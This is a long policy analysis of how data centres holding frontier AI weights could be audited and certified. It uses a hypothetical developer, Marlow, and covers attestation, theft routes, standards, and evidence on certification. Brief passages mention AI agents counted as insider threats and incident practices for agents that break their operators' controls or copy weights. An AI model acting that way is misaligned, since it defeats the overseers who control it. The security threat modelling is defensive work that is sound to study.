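| Rules | When someone would assess the new hall |
|---|---|
| SAS-SM, if Marlow reports the change | By about April 2027, if GSMA asks for an audit straight away |
| SAS-SM, if Marlow does not report it | At the renewal audit, in March 2028 at the earliest |
| ISO/IEC 27001, with a yearly audit each June | June 2027, if the auditors choose to visit the hall |
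| SOC 2, with reports for July to June | During the audit for the year to June 2027, if the hall is in scope |
| SCIF | Before anyone uses the hall for protected material |

For an unreported hall under GSMA's rules, the gap would be:

January 2027 to March 2028 = 14 months

Even the three months in the best SAS-SM case are too long, because a thief could copy the model in minutes over a fast link. A scheme for weights should follow the SCIF rule and keep weights out of a new hall until an assessor has approved it. Marlow could test the machines with a dummy model in the meantime.

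The new hall's network would also have to stay separate during this period. If engineers connected it to the first hall on opening day, an intruder in the new hall might reach weights still in the first. The connection would then weaken the part of A that the auditors had approved.

### Keeping evidence current between audits

Some evidence could come from the machines themselves. In hardware attestation, a chip proves to an outside computer what it is and how its owner has configured it. The process has four steps:

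1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. An auditor's computer sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the number together with cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
4. The auditor's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

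Chips with this feature are already on sale. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, computing policy researcher Aarne (2025) proposed extending it to a whole data centre. The system would combine reports from processors, AI chips and network equipment with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras whose footage they can view. Developers could then prove from moment to moment that they were meeting security requirements, ideally without showing anyone the weights or all of their code.

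At A, attestation would help most with the machines auditors had already approved. If someone installed altered firmware in March 2027, the chip's next report would not match the approved list. Without attestation, the change might go unnoticed until the renewal audit a year later.

It would be much less useful for finding the new hall, because a system that checks 10,000 registered chips gives no warning about 2,000 that nobody registered. An auditor could compare the register with something harder to hide, such as the electricity meter. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts:

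10,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 14 megawatts

12,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 16.8 megawatts

If the register listed 10,000 chips and the meter showed nearly 17 megawatts, the auditor would have good reason to visit. Comparing the two would not reveal a small room with a few storage drives, although those drives could hold the whole model.

The reports also have to leave the site, which is difficult if Marlow limits outgoing data. With reports of 4 kilobytes each, a single round from 10,000 chips would come to 40 megabytes. At RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour:

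40,000 kilobytes ÷ 400 kilobytes per hour = 100 hours, or just over four days

It would be better for the auditors to keep their own sealed computer at A. It would check every chip each hour and send out only a short signed summary. The auditors would have to inspect the computer and its seals on each visit, since anyone who took control of it could falsely report that all was well.

Attestation is weakest against people who can handle the hardware. Someone with enough skill and time alone with a machine might extract its key and use it to forge reports. Cameras would help by recording who opened the rack. To make the footage tamper-evident, each camera could sign its recordings and link every segment to the one before, so that any deletion would leave a gap. Cameras and attestation work better together because attestation might catch software changes that the cameras would miss.

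Somebody would still have to look at the footage. The auditors could check a few random hours each month against the access logs and Marlow's list of visitors. They might notice builders carrying racks into a room that was not on the floor plan. The footage would also help a thief plan a break-in, so the auditors' office would need protection too.

In his May 2025 talk, Aarne said that the protocols and physical security technologies still needed research, and that regulators could not require this kind of evidence without precise standards. None of the schemes compared here is known to accept it in place of an audit. Marlow could still start with the chips it has, and agree with its certifier to treat it as a notifiable event when a machine fails a check or stops reporting.

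## Would an accredited site stop the theft of weights?

Accreditation would probably prevent some thefts by ordinary criminals, but there is no evidence that it would stop a capable state. The audits available today examine doors, logins and staff screening fairly well. They are much weaker on altered components, hidden signals and traffic between AI chips, which states are better able to exploit than criminals are. Research from other fields supports basic security controls more strongly than certificates, but none of it concerns model weights.

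### How weights could leave

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, describes three ways to send stolen weights out of a data centre: over the main networks, over the management networks, or through a covert channel. A covert channel carries data by means not designed for communication, such as tiny changes in the timing of permitted messages. The table adds routes that depend on people, suppliers or physical access. Its last column describes typical commercial audits unless it names another scheme.

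| Route | How it might happen at Marlow | Would a site audit examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | A thief with a researcher's login copies the model out of site A | Partly: logins, firewalls and logs, but seldom how much data can leave |
| Stray copy | A researcher leaves the weights on a badly configured server | Only if the server is in scope and somebody knows about it |
| Management network | An intruder at the office, C, takes over the controllers in A's servers | Partly: GSMA audits the administrators' room, but an ISO scope can leave it out |
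| Covert channel | A hidden program at A leaks the weights through permitted traffic | Not normally |
| Side channel | Someone near the building records radio or power signals and works out a key | Not normally, except in government secure rooms |
| Insider | An administrator copies a checkpoint | Partly: screening, access rights and logs |
| Supplier | Someone plants a backdoor in a component before delivery | Partly: how Marlow chooses suppliers, but rarely the components |
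| Stolen hardware | A technician carries a drive out of A or the backup store, D | Yes, at the sites that the auditors visit |

Researchers are one source of stray copies. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's guide to these attacks, warns that a wrong setting can also create them.

Weights have one advantage over most secrets. IAPS considers them uniquely defensible because a file of several terabytes is impossible to memorise and hard to send out unnoticed. Suppose a covert channel at site A could carry 1,000 bits per second. Sending the 0.5-terabyte compressed model would take:

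4,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 4,000,000,000 seconds, or about 127 years

A 256-bit encryption key, however, would leak in about a quarter of a second. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted drive from D would need only that key to read it. Auditors should therefore check whether a slow leak could carry keys before dismissing it as harmless.

Research secrets are also small. Thiergart noted in her 2025 talk that an important one may be just a couple of lines of code, so a limit on outgoing data that protects the weights would do little to stop their theft. Someone could also imitate the model without stealing it. In a distillation attack, which Guo and Tomlinson include in their NIST draft, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains a smaller one on the answers. The attacker needs only the public service, so Marlow would have to look for this in its customers'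 behaviour at site B.

The side-channel and supplier routes are the hardest for an auditor to assess. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. Independent researchers struggle to check because manufacturers keep their designs private, and an ordinary auditor would have the same problem.

### Where the common standards fall short

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The standards included ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices, and four NIST documents: the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. The foundation found that the most common standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls are still essential for it.

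The analysis covers only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant. Neither of Marlow's main sites fits this description, since A is in a rented building and B serves customers from a provider's cloud. The foundation expects other arrangements to complicate the problem.

One gap concerns internal traffic. Traditional defences inspect data as it enters or leaves a site, or as it crosses between sections of a network. In a training cluster, most of the data moves between chips, much too fast for ordinary inspection. Take the earlier example in which each copy of the model produces a two-terabyte gradient every 20 seconds:

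2,000 gigabytes ÷ 20 seconds = 100 gigabytes per second

That is 80 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit link to the outside world. If a thief moved the weights between machines inside the cluster, the transfer might look like part of the training run. The thief is much easier to catch at the boundary, which is another reason to measure outgoing data there.

The foundation found a second gap in existing standards, which don't adequately cover who can read or alter checkpoints. Auditors of ordinary business data usually favour plenty of backups, but each extra backup of a model's weights gives thieves another copy to target.

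The foundation also worries about the firmware in AI chips, network cards and switches. Only a few companies make some of this equipment, so a buyer has little power to demand evidence of how they protect it. Marlow could ask a chip supplier for an inspection, but might have nowhere else to buy chips if the supplier refused.

Detection is difficult for two reasons. Monitoring tools that work in an office may be unable to keep up with a cluster, and stopping the cluster to investigate is expensive. If Marlow had 10,000 chips and valued each at $3 an hour, a one-day stop would cost:

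10,000 × $3 × 24 = $720,000

Managers might hesitate to spend that on a suspicious log entry. Guo and Tomlinson add that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Staff could easily mistake an intruder's restart of a server for another fault.

The foundation found that data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals, except for classified work. It also considers the systems that control power and cooling more important when the attacker is a state. Attacks on those systems may aim at sabotage instead of theft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The report behind the article redacts the details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

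Until an AI-specific standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting NIST's controls for high-impact systems to AI clusters through a supplement called an overlay. The overlay would treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems and give the management plane the strongest protection. These are sensible additions to an audit of site A. But the foundation compared documents and did not inspect sites, so some developers may already have filled these gaps with their own controls.

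### What NIST's draft adds

Guo and Tomlinson published their draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026, after the US government called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres in its AI Action Plan. SP 800-239 covers training and running models, including on shared machines, so it fits Marlow's site B better than the foundation's work does.

Sharing creates some problems that a single tenant would not have. If software fails to clear a chip's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together. They rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats.

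The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, perimeter, staff, power and cooling controls, and supply chain to related work. Guo and Tomlinson do describe insiders and suppliers as threats, and they count autonomous AI agents among the insiders.

Even within the computing environment, the draft offers few requirements that an auditor could test. For example, Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but they don't suggest a rate. They criticise traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" and call for automatic logging wherever data moves. Such logging would help with the ageing evidence described in the previous section, provided an intruder could not alter the logs.

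They are more optimistic about zero trust, an approach in which systems check every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. They think it prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. This seems too strong, because an attacker who controls an authorised administrator's account can make requests that pass the checks.

The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. In late August, Guo and Tomlinson's page on the NIST website listed no later version, though NIST may have revised the draft since.

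### Do security controls reduce incidents?

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is a poor test of certification. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look effective even if it did nothing. Firms may also improve their security in response to an attack, which would make the improvements look harmful.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve the second problem. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021, to which 2,020 of 2,500 firms replied, and analysed the 993 firms that knew about government security instructions from 2017. Firms answered questions about 20 precautions and about whether they had had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months, and 46% of the 993 said they had.

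At first, firms that took more precautions appeared to have more incidents. Gandal and colleagues then used the 2017 instructions to identify firms that had probably tightened their security before the incidents in the survey.

| | Fully implemented the instructions | Did so partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Firms with an incident | 42% | 49% |

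A simplified version of their method divides the difference in incidents by the difference in precautions:

(42 − 49) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6 percentage points for each extra precaution

Their full model also accounts for firms' size, industry and use of cloud services, since these affect how attractive a firm is to attackers. For the riskiest firms, they estimate that adopting six basic precautions cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six are strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

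This is good evidence that basic controls work, but the size of the effect is less certain. The whole estimate depends on a difference of about one precaution between the two groups. If the firms that followed the instructions were also more careful in ways the survey did not measure, the model would overstate the effect of the precautions. The firms reported their own precautions, and "incidents" included failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident said they suffered harm.

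Gandal and colleagues studied security controls rather than certificates, but their results suggest that a certificate would help if it led a firm to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped.

### Evidence on certificates

The most quoted figure on certification is for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme based on five basic controls. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, unrelated to the American NCSC that oversees the SCIF rules), certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's anniversary, a minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme worked.

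The claims figure does not prove that. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024:

31,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.6%

The few organisations that volunteer for certification could easily be more careful than everyone else. To isolate the effect of the certificate, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with similar insurance, ideally before and after certification. Insurance claims are also a poor measure of theft, because a company that never notices a stolen copy won't file a claim.

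Surveys of certificate holders don't show whether accreditation would stop the theft of weights either. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a security vendor's summary of an official evaluation, reports that 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. The respondents were giving their opinion of a certificate they had chosen to get.

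Results for ISO/IEC 27001 are mixed. In a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators summarised by NTNU, a Norwegian university, certification had a significant positive predicted effect on the technical security of small operators. The results were inconclusive for medium-sized operators and indicated a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may have had more basic problems for certification to fix. The negative result for large operators is harder to explain and might reflect other differences between the operators.

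Some researchers have looked at share prices instead. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found a positive reaction to 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification, whereas Gandal and colleagues cite an international study that found a negative one. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a certificate, and investors can't inspect a firm's security.

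Breaches at certified firms might seem like better evidence, but a list of them would mean little without the number of certified firms that escaped. Many breaches also stay secret. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, having judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government. Industry estimates in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) suggest that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. Suppose 30 in every 100 certified firms and 30 in every 100 uncertified firms suffered a breach, but certified firms were better at detecting and reporting them:

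Certified: 30 ÷ 3 = 10 reported breaches

Uncertified: 30 ÷ 30 = 1 reported breach

Certified firms would appear ten times worse even though the true rates were the same. No known published study compares thefts at certified and uncertified data centres.

The evidence of failures is clearer for certified products. According to *sec-certs* (2023), researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. One of the two main schemes it studies is FIPS 140, the US standard for the hardware modules that would protect Marlow's keys. A product certificate also applies only to a fixed configuration, so an auditor at site A should check that the module's software version matches the certificate, then look for vulnerabilities found since certification.

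### When a certificate attracts the wrong applicants

A voluntary certificate can appeal most to organisations that have something to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million popular websites. He used SiteAdvisor's automated tests for junk email, harmful downloads and similar problems to compare sites that displayed privacy seals with sites that did not.

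| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine's privacy scheme | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

The TRUSTe result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at more complex sites. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own assessments and was paid by the sites it certified. BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and did better in the simple comparison, but its sample was too small to show a reliable advantage. It was also slow, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

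Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could follow the rules and still send its users hundreds of emails. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion after an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified.

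TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right, because TRUSTe described the effect of certification and Edelman measured who had a certificate. Suppose 8% of TRUSTe's applicants were untrustworthy at first, and the changes TRUSTe required cut this to 5.4%. Certification would have improved the applicants, but a visitor would still have been safer on average at a site without the seal.

The same distinction applies to data centres. If a government required every site with frontier weights to have a certificate, operators with poor security could not use it to stand out, and the main question would be how much the requirement improved their security. If certificates remained voluntary, Marlow would also have to ask why a particular storage company wanted one, and whether it had looked for a lenient auditor.

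### Paperwork or a minimum standard?

Critics worry that certification leads firms to spend on whatever an auditor can check. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) describes a certificate as a "badge" that a firm can display, while other investments may protect the firm better but bring no such publicity. Marlow could easily advertise a new certificate for site A, but it would find it harder to win customers by announcing that it had halved its outgoing data limit, even though the lower limit would do more to slow a thief.

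Customers can also struggle to find out how a certified firm works or how it was audited. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of small Danish firms, one participant said of a company with a SOC 2 report that "you have to trust that they actually do it" when developing software. Another participant's firm had met ISO/IEC 27001 but skipped certification because of the cost, and because losing a certificate later would look bad. An uncertified firm may therefore be just as secure as a certified one. Tozzi, in *ISO 27001 Compliance*, argues that it is hard to judge how well a certificate reflects good security without knowing who audits a data centre, how often and against which controls.

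The best reply is that many organisations still lack basic precautions. The Israeli survey found that only 37% of firms had all six, so a certificate that required them would make most firms change something. Frontier developers and large cloud providers probably have them already, so smaller companies, such as the storage company at D, would benefit most.

A certificate with a specific scope can also show customers what the assessors did not check. Customers can then ask about an activity marked as out of scope, which is much harder when a data centre only promises "industry-leading security".

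A certificate also gives the parties to a contract a definite requirement to enforce. If Marlow's contract with the colocation company required a current certificate covering the hall, Marlow could simply check for one, whereas the two could argue for months about whether a broken camera breached a requirement for "reasonable security". Coalfire's *AI Governance* reports that AI companies' suppliers must be prepared to meet contractual requirements such as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's controls. Coalfire has an interest in saying this because it sells audit services, but CoreWeave's terms for its colocation providers are a real example of such requirements.

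IAPS makes a broader case for a dedicated standard. A private company does not bear the full cost of a theft that harms national security, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing one. With a standard, governments could set conditions for purchases and exports, and insurers and customers could compare sites. The standard would have to cover the theft routes above, because a contract that requires a certificate without that coverage does little to protect the weights, even though it is easy to enforce.

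### Which attackers does the evidence cover?

The evidence is strongest for attackers at RAND's SL1 and SL2, who range from amateurs to professionals making opportunistic attempts. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe the scheme as a guard against the most common cyberattacks, so even a perfect study of its insurance claims would provide little evidence about more determined attackers. The Israeli survey covers a wider range of incidents but does not identify the attackers.

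The evidence for SL3 is indirect. Two-factor login and prompt updates should also hinder a criminal syndicate, but a syndicate with ten professionals and several months can look for another way in. None of the studies above measured whether certified firms suffered fewer thefts by their own staff.

There is no statistical evidence that certification would stop attackers at SL4 or SL5. IAPS reports that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and that Chinese state groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years. US federal systems normally need formal authorisation, so authorisation has not been enough to keep states out. It may still have prevented other attacks, though there is no way to count them.

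At these levels, any argument that a site is secure has to rely on its design and on direct tests of its defences, such as the one-way links in RAND's proposed inference sites. Each test would examine a route that a thief might use, but none would prove that a state could not steal the weights.

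## Who should write the standard and check the sites?

Nobody yet has the job of certifying sites that hold frontier weights. The main proposals would give it to a US regulator, a federal purchasing programme, an industry consortium, or private auditors under public supervision. For a developer like Marlow, a regulator would probably leave the fewest gaps, if its powers also covered the companies that host the weights. NIST and RAND have begun writing technical requirements, which any of these bodies could use.

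### Lessons from other industries

The fullest comparison is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, in which Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how the US gets private organisations to protect dangerous materials and sensitive data. They chose regimes that differed in who led them, what they protected and whether participation was compulsory. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They count seven regimes, but their list has eight because it includes FedRAMP.

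| Regime | Who runs it | A weakness that Mitch and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Government | Cybersecurity guidance went over ten years without a review, and the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity grid | An industry body, with government backing | Some companies did not fully follow the rules while they were voluntary |
| Nuclear power | Government | None singled out |
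| Contractors with classified information | Government | The cost deters small firms |
| Contractors with other sensitive defence information | Government | Firms that vouched for their own security lacked required controls |
| Health records | Government | At one point, 60 investigators for over a million organisations |
| Payment cards | Industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure firms got certificates |
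| FedRAMP | Government | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorised cloud services |

The evidence is clearest against self-certification. The US Defense Department let contractors certify their own security until audits in 2019 found that some had no two-factor login. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing a sample of organisations. These findings count against the SL5 draft (Thiergart et al.), which would let a company's own security chief accredit its rooms.

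### RAND's four designs

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to develop four options for AI. Under one of these, government-enforced standards, Congress would turn NIST's AI centre into a regulator. Developers would fall into three tiers by how much computing they used in training. The top tier would have to defend against hostile states, and government specialists could test them by trying to break in. The regulator could order repairs, impose fines and halt training.

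Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, which covers cloud services, to the developers whose models run on them. It would then include the developers' own training systems, which a cloud service's authorisation does not cover. An accredited assessor would test each developer, and the authorisation might last two years.

Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium to write the rules, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. The consortium could build on two existing groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, although neither works on the necessary scale.

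The last option is self-regulation with government help. Developers would choose their own security measures, and the government would offer technical standards, threat intelligence, break-in tests and help vetting staff.

| Design | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
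| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with public help | Low | Low | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on whether a developer can opt out. A regulator can set strict rules because every developer above the threshold has to follow them, whereas a purchasing programme or a consortium must keep its rules lenient enough for companies to join. Industry's main advantage is expertise. Developers may know which cheap controls work better than expensive ones, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

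The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to tell which regimes produced the best security, and they spoke to few current employees of AI developers. Elsewhere in the report, they describe the burden of industry certification as "moderate". They favour government-led rules if policymakers believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but a lighter approach may be enough if policymakers are less worried.

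The tiers in the government design could also produce odd results. In Mitch and colleagues' example, the top tier starts at 10²⁶ training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, if the model uses all its weights every time. For Marlow's trillion-weight model and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵. Marlow would drop to the middle tier and no longer have to defend against states, although the stolen file would be the same size and nearly as useful. A regulator could avoid this by also testing what the model can do.

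### The standards under construction

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's July 2026 workshop followed from that. The event's web page, *Securing AI Data Center*, lists a Defense Department supercomputing programme among the organisers, and the agenda lists an official from ODNI, which oversees the SCIF rules, as giving the opening remarks. The eventual standard may therefore reflect the needs of defence and intelligence agencies as well as companies.

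Tomlinson, of NIST's AI centre, presented the framework for data centre security standards at the workshop. In their draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson call the framework for the whole data centre "an ongoing effort" and expect guidelines for the computing environment to become one part of it. NIST does not appear to have published the framework since, so it is not yet clear whether it will provide for inspections or certificates.

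By October, the centre had apparently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it had worked with two other agencies on ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include restricting agents' ability to copy weights and using independent external auditors. The practices would help an assessor examine Marlow's use of agents, but they are not a standard for a site.

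Guidance that NIST calls voluntary often becomes compulsory for some companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that federal contractors must already follow SP 800-53 under procurement rules and FedRAMP. A future data centre standard could become compulsory in the same way, without a new law, but it would then bind Marlow only if Marlow wanted federal business.

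RAND's work is further along. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed the controls for developers to adopt in stages over 6 to 12 months. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, which the Foundation for American Innovation also suggests as a starting point, so assessors who already work on FedRAMP should find many of them familiar.

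Before RAND's standard, a claim to have reached SL3 was largely a matter of opinion. In late 2026 the Financial Times cited two people who said leading developers were at or just below that level, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. With a public list of controls, an outside assessor could check such a claim item by item. RAND cannot make anyone adopt its standard, so a regulator, customer or consortium would have to require it.

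IAPS wants NIST to lead the work and write a standard in phases. The first phase would collect today's best practices, and later phases would add protection against the most capable states. NIST's Computer Security Division would work with its AI centre, the defence and homeland security departments, the NSA and industry. IAPS argues that this is urgent because companies are building data centres now, and adding security features later is harder and more expensive.

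Companies may build to the first phase and then resist the cost of the second. NIST could reduce this risk by publishing the second phase's building requirements early. Marlow could then leave room for shielding and separate cable routes at a new site, even if it did not install them straight away.

### Auditing the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the developer as a whole, not just its buildings. Private auditors would examine confidential information and check the company's claims about four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by its AI, information security and wider social harm. Weight theft falls under information security, so a site visit would be a small part of the audit.

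They argue that auditors who examine one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole, which they call an "abstraction error". Even if the hall at A has excellent locks and the administrators at C follow every rule, Marlow's management could let researchers copy checkpoints to a test server in another building. Accurate audits of both sites would not reveal the server. An audit limited to public products could also miss an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable one to steal.

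Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
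| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL indicates how thorough an audit is, while RAND's security levels describe a site's defences. An AAL-2 audit could show that Marlow had reached only SL2, and auditors doing a weaker AAL-1 audit might accept its claim to be at SL4, so a customer would need to know both levels.

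An audit this broad could easily be shallow, because auditors who also have to study misuse and social harm might spend only an hour at the backup store. They could solve this by using specialist site audits as evidence and concentrating on weaknesses between the sites, such as stray copies and shared logins. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing firms to bring in subcontractors where they lack expertise.

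They also want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If the finding for A assumed a single training hall, it would lapse on the day Marlow opened the second.

### Who chooses the auditors and who can withdraw approval?

| Design | Who checks Marlow | What Marlow risks if it won't fix a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors | Fines and a halt to training or release |
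| Authorisation for federal use | An accredited assessor that Marlow chooses | Its federal business |
| Industry certification | An auditor that the consortium accredits | Its certificate and some of its reputation |
| Self-regulation with public help | Marlow, with government testers if it wants them | Only the commercial damage |
| Company-wide private audits | A private auditor with a public supervisor | A good report, and any contract or insurance that depends on one |

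An assessor that Marlow chooses has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. The consortium has a similar problem because the developers that need certificates would sit on its committees. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies cannot shop for an easy auditor, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for new ways of paying auditors. GSMA's eSIM scheme already uses one, in which the scheme owner collects the fee and selects the auditing companies.

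Somebody would still have to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Government inspectors do not depend on fees, but their superiors may want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones and discourage anything that slows them down. A board with fixed terms and a duty to publish its decisions would help inspectors resist that pressure. Mitch and colleagues propose a five-member board, which the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm.

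A regulator would also need more than fines. Suppose Marlow has annual revenue of $5 billion and leaves a critical fault unrepaired. In Mitch and colleagues' example, fines for a critical violation start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, up to 2% of revenue:

2% × $5 billion = $100 million

($100 million − $10 million) ÷ $5 million per day = 18 days

After that, Marlow would face no further fines for waiting. The power to halt training would give developers a much stronger reason to act, though they could fairly object that one bad lock should not stop a whole company. The regulator could address that objection by barring weights from the faulty site and leaving the others open.

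A consortium's power is weaker because an expelled member can carry on training models. Its founders could cite the electricity industry as a precedent for starting with voluntary rules, which Congress made enforceable in 2005. But that was 40 years after the blackout that led to the rules, and AI developers may not have that long.

### Classified threats and secret findings

A standard for SL4 or SL5 has to account for what foreign intelligence services can do, and much of the best information about them is classified. Government inspectors could use this information directly. Private auditors and some of Marlow's staff would need security clearances and suitable rooms.

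Similar arrangements already exist for testing models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's AI centre can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, with evaluators from several agencies. The agreements do not cover site inspections, but a government that can arrange this testing could probably arrange inspections too.

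The government could also turn secret intelligence into a public requirement, such as shielding a particular type of cable, without saying who had learned to exploit it. Companies would reasonably dislike paying for an unexplained precaution, so a few security-cleared engineers from each developer could review the evidence and suggest cheaper alternatives.

Inspection results need protection too, because a thief could use a full report on a site to decide where to start. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would see a summary or an edited copy.

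The US government has gone further in its review of unreleased models by keeping the whole framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that companies need to know what triggers a review. She suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods classified, as export rules have done with encryption. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* treats the secrecy as less of a problem, because there are few mature methods to reveal and early knowledge of a model's cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable.

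De Mooy's approach would work well for buildings, where assessors have decades of experience. A public certificate could state the requirements, level, date and scope, and a confidential annex for customers such as Marlow could cover the floor plans and weaknesses.

### Small firms and sites abroad

Security rules cost small firms proportionately more. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the rules for defence work as a barrier to entry. Mitch and colleagues' proposed tiers would spare small developers the most expensive requirements, and the government could offer free training, as it does for small defence contractors.

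Tiers based on training would not cover the storage company at D, which trains nothing. They would also miss a small startup that ran a copy of Marlow's model on its own machines under licence, even though a thief could steal the model from there. The rules should therefore apply to anyone who holds frontier weights and vary with how they hold them. If the checkpoints at D are always encrypted, a short list of requirements might be enough. The startup would need much stronger protection, and if it could not afford that, it could use the model through Marlow's public service instead.

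Sites abroad are harder to check. IAPS expects energy shortages and permitting delays to push many new data centres outside the West. An American regulator would need the host country's permission to inspect them, and few governments would want the NSA to test a site by trying to break in. The regulator could make inspection a condition of exporting the chips, but that would give it little power over a site that already had them.

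Foreign governments may also prefer their own standards. The specification published in June 2026 by ETSI, a European standards body, prohibits remote access to root accounts (those with full control of a machine), according to Help Net Security. It also provides for verifiable records of how a developer trained its model. A European data centre could meet all of ETSI's requirements and still fail an American audit with different ones.

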